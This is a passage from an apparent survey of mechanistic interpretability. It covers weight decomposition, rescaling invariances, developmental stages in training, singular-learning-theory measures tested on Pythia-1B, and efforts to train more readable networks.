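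The method removes pieces in random combinations and in combinations that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly dispensable pieces together could wrongly classify both as dispensable. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, which shows that the network uses them.

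Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed per token. The original model's validation loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 when dispensable pieces were randomly removed, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its pretraining compute. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance gave 2.94, which corresponds to about 12% of that compute. So the decomposition misses a good deal of what the model learned late in training.

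Weight decomposition has a clear advantage in how it uses extra capacity. When an SAE or a similar tool gets more latents, it often splits one general feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to the decomposition eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In their comparison, transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input, used almost every latent they had. Weight decomposition also gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

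The pieces don't have to follow the architecture's divisions. For example, one query piece and one key piece together directed attention towards recent tokens across several attention heads. Analyzing each head as a separate unit would have split this mechanism across the heads.

The main weakness is that an adversary can still find harmful combinations of supposedly dispensable pieces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit faint interference between unrelated pieces.

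Another proposal is to decompose the weight change from fine-tuning, or even from a single training step. The theory gives this some support, because activations barely change in lazy fine-tuning, which makes the weight change more informative to study. But that change may be spread over so many weights that it has no short description.

### Ignoring arbitrary differences

Networks that compute the same function can differ in ways that tell us nothing about what they compute. One example is to rescale a ReLU neuron, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. For a neuron with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, the effects are:

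| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the activation | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output when we remove the neuron | 1 | 1 |

If we ranked neurons by activation alone, this one would rank higher even though its role hasn't changed. A method should therefore report quantities that don't depend on the rescaling, like those in the last two rows.

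Some methods already account for changes to the weights that don't affect what the network computes. In the weight decomposition, multiplying v_c by 10 and dividing u_c by 10 leaves the piece unchanged, so Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece's activation by the length of u_c before comparing pieces. They also analyse query and key matrices through their product, because the attention scores depend only on the product.

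Curvature needs a similar correction. In the copying network, the solution (10, 0.1) is much sharper than (1, 1), but the difference disappears if we measure each weight's change as a fraction of the weight.

The random seed also determines some arbitrary choices, such as which wave frequencies a network uses for modular addition, so "this network adds with waves" is a better description than a list of frequencies. Biderman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, citing a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons involved changed. A claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects a certain kind of word may therefore not apply to other networks, even if it is true of the one studied.

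How a network divides its scale between layers doesn't affect its current output, but it does affect how the network learns from further training, so anyone who wants to predict the effects of fine-tuning needs to know it. And because ReLU is applied to each neuron separately, we can't freely rotate a hidden layer, so individual neurons can sometimes be meaningful units.

### Watching the structure form

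A network that starts from small weights often learns in stages, so a structure can be easier to identify when it first appears than after others have formed on top of it. Researchers can look for these early structures in checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows a small language model through five stages that earlier work had identified. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, including some with gaps. It then develops attention heads that look at the previous token, followed by induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, they predict "B" after a later "A". The earlier work didn't determine what mainly changes in the fifth stage. The order in which the heads develop makes sense because an induction head usually relies on information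 from a previous-token head. This resembles a staircase function, in which learning one term makes the next easier to learn.

Studying training can also show that a structure isn't worth explaining. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, which made them seem promising to interpret. Biderman and colleagues describe how these neurons turned out to harm performance. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues explained them as a remnant of early training. Someone who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it works.

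The best evidence comes from experiments that change when a structure forms. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improved. They changed when this representation formed and confirmed that it led to the improvement in grammar.

Singular learning theory offers ways to find such events without knowing the mechanism in advance. The local learning coefficient (LLC) shows when the geometry around the current weights changes. Susceptibilities are more specific because they connect parts of the network to parts of the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) estimates them for a single checkpoint by sampling weights near the trained ones. Roughly, an attention head helps to predict a token if changes to the head that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on that token, and it suppresses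 the token if those changes lower the token's loss.

A direct test on a larger model gave mixed results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints, learns to close nested brackets. They first removed parts of the model to find which ones the task depends on, and identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components. Then they measured the curvature associated with each component's weights at 154 checkpoints.

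Changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in its importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Replacing each component's own importance with the median for all components only lowered the correlation to 0.50. So curvature can be used to detect that something in the model is changing, but it's much worse for identifying which components are changing.

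Redundancy causes another problem. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing one matters much less than removing all eight. The sum of their curvatures had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects of removing them individually, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing them together.

The LLC estimates ranked components fairly well at the end of training, with a correlation of 0.64 with the effects of removing them. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. They also found that the usual sampler moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its estimates no longer described the region near the trained weights. A simpler measure, which changes a component's output by a few percent and records the effect on the predictions, gave a correlation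 of 0.97, but this is a small intervention of the kind that the geometric measures were supposed to replace.

### Training networks to be readable

Developers could train networks whose structure is easier to read instead of improving the tools. Theory identifies several choices that might help. Small initial weights encourage networks to form a few distinct features, and the balance between layers affects whether image filters become edge detectors. In the copying experiments, writing each weight matrix as a product of two matrices removed residual weights that the task didn't require. However, stronger feature learning doesn't guarantee readable features, and all these effects come from small models.

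Making a network more readable by removing superposition can increase its error or require a wider hidden layer. In the example with two features and one hidden number, suppose each feature is active 10% of the time. If we forbid superposition, the error rises from 0.003 to 0.031. Adding a second hidden number would avoid the increase, but it would double the width of the hidden layer.

The same trade-off appears in experiments with language models. In another 2022 study, Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function so that large activations suppressed small ones. In one model, the share of neurons that appeared interpretable rose from about 35% to 60%. But the network needed an extra normalization step to recover its performance, and that step may have let it carry other features in the small activations. If so, the change probably hid some of the superposition instead of removing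 it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that enforce sparse features, sparse weights or sparse attention during training. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. On simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that training can produce simpler circuits, but the method needs far too much computation to be used for a leading language model.

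Training data might be easier to change than a model's internal structure. *Patterning* (2026) treats susceptibilities as a link between the two. Developers could in principle use that link in reverse and choose data that favour the structure they want. This would require reliable measurements, and the results from Pythia-1B suggest we don't yet have them for larger models.

Changing the optimizer is another possibility, since Adam, Muon and gradient descent can reach different solutions and learn features in different orders. But no theorem connects the quantities these optimizers keep small with how easily a person can understand the resulting network.

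Open Philanthropy is sceptical of proposals for more interpretable architectures, which it says have had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It asks researchers to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70M, which is very small, and to check that the new model is easier to interpret. Rewriting part of a network as a logical circuit or in natural language isn't enough by itself, since the new description may be just as hard to understand.

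### How far the methods have come

Few of these methods came directly from theory. The gradient outer products and the geometric measures did, while weight decomposition and sparse training mostly grew out of interpretability research. They have also reached different stages:

| Idea | What researchers have shown on language models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matching SAEs to geometry | Different designs find different concepts | A way to know the geometry in advance |
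| Gradient outer products | Detection and steering in models with up to 70 billion parameters | A clear advantage over linear probes |
| Weight decomposition | Readable pieces in a model with 67 million parameters | Larger models and better robustness |
| Geometric measures during training | A correlation with importance in a model with a billion parameters | Reliable location of mechanisms in natural text |
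| Training for readability | Smaller circuits in small models | Competitive performance |

Results from toy models may not transfer to full language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of a full language model is a long way off, but argue that partial theories can still be useful. For example, developers tune a learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. That example is encouraging, but a wrong interpretation can look convincing for years, unlike a wrong learning rate, which soon shows up in the loss. Biderman and colleagues cite work on BERT, an older language model whose neurons seemed to encode simple concepts only because researchers had examined them with narrow datasets.

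Another difficulty is that researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. A network's representation of the months could count as one feature (a circle), two (its coordinates) or twelve (one for each month). Without a definition, two methods can find different numbers of features in the same network, and both counts could be correct. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition among their ten open problems, and ask how it would relate to the lazy and rich regimes. A theorist can say that hidden activations changed a lot during training, but this doesn't tell us whether any of the changes correspond to a concept a person would recognize.

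Some researchers think a full explanation is the wrong goal. Simon and colleagues describe a split between an ambitious camp, which wants a complete scientific account of what networks compute, and a pragmatic camp, which wants tools for particular problems. For example, someone who only needs to detect hallucinations can use a logistic probe without knowing how the model stores facts. On HaluEval, a logistic probe was almost as accurate as the best alternative.

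Theory still matters for a targeted tool because a probe has its own inductive biases and may learn a shortcut. For example, if long answers contain more errors in a hallucination detector's training set, the detector may learn to flag long answers. Developers should therefore test it on short wrong answers and long correct ones.
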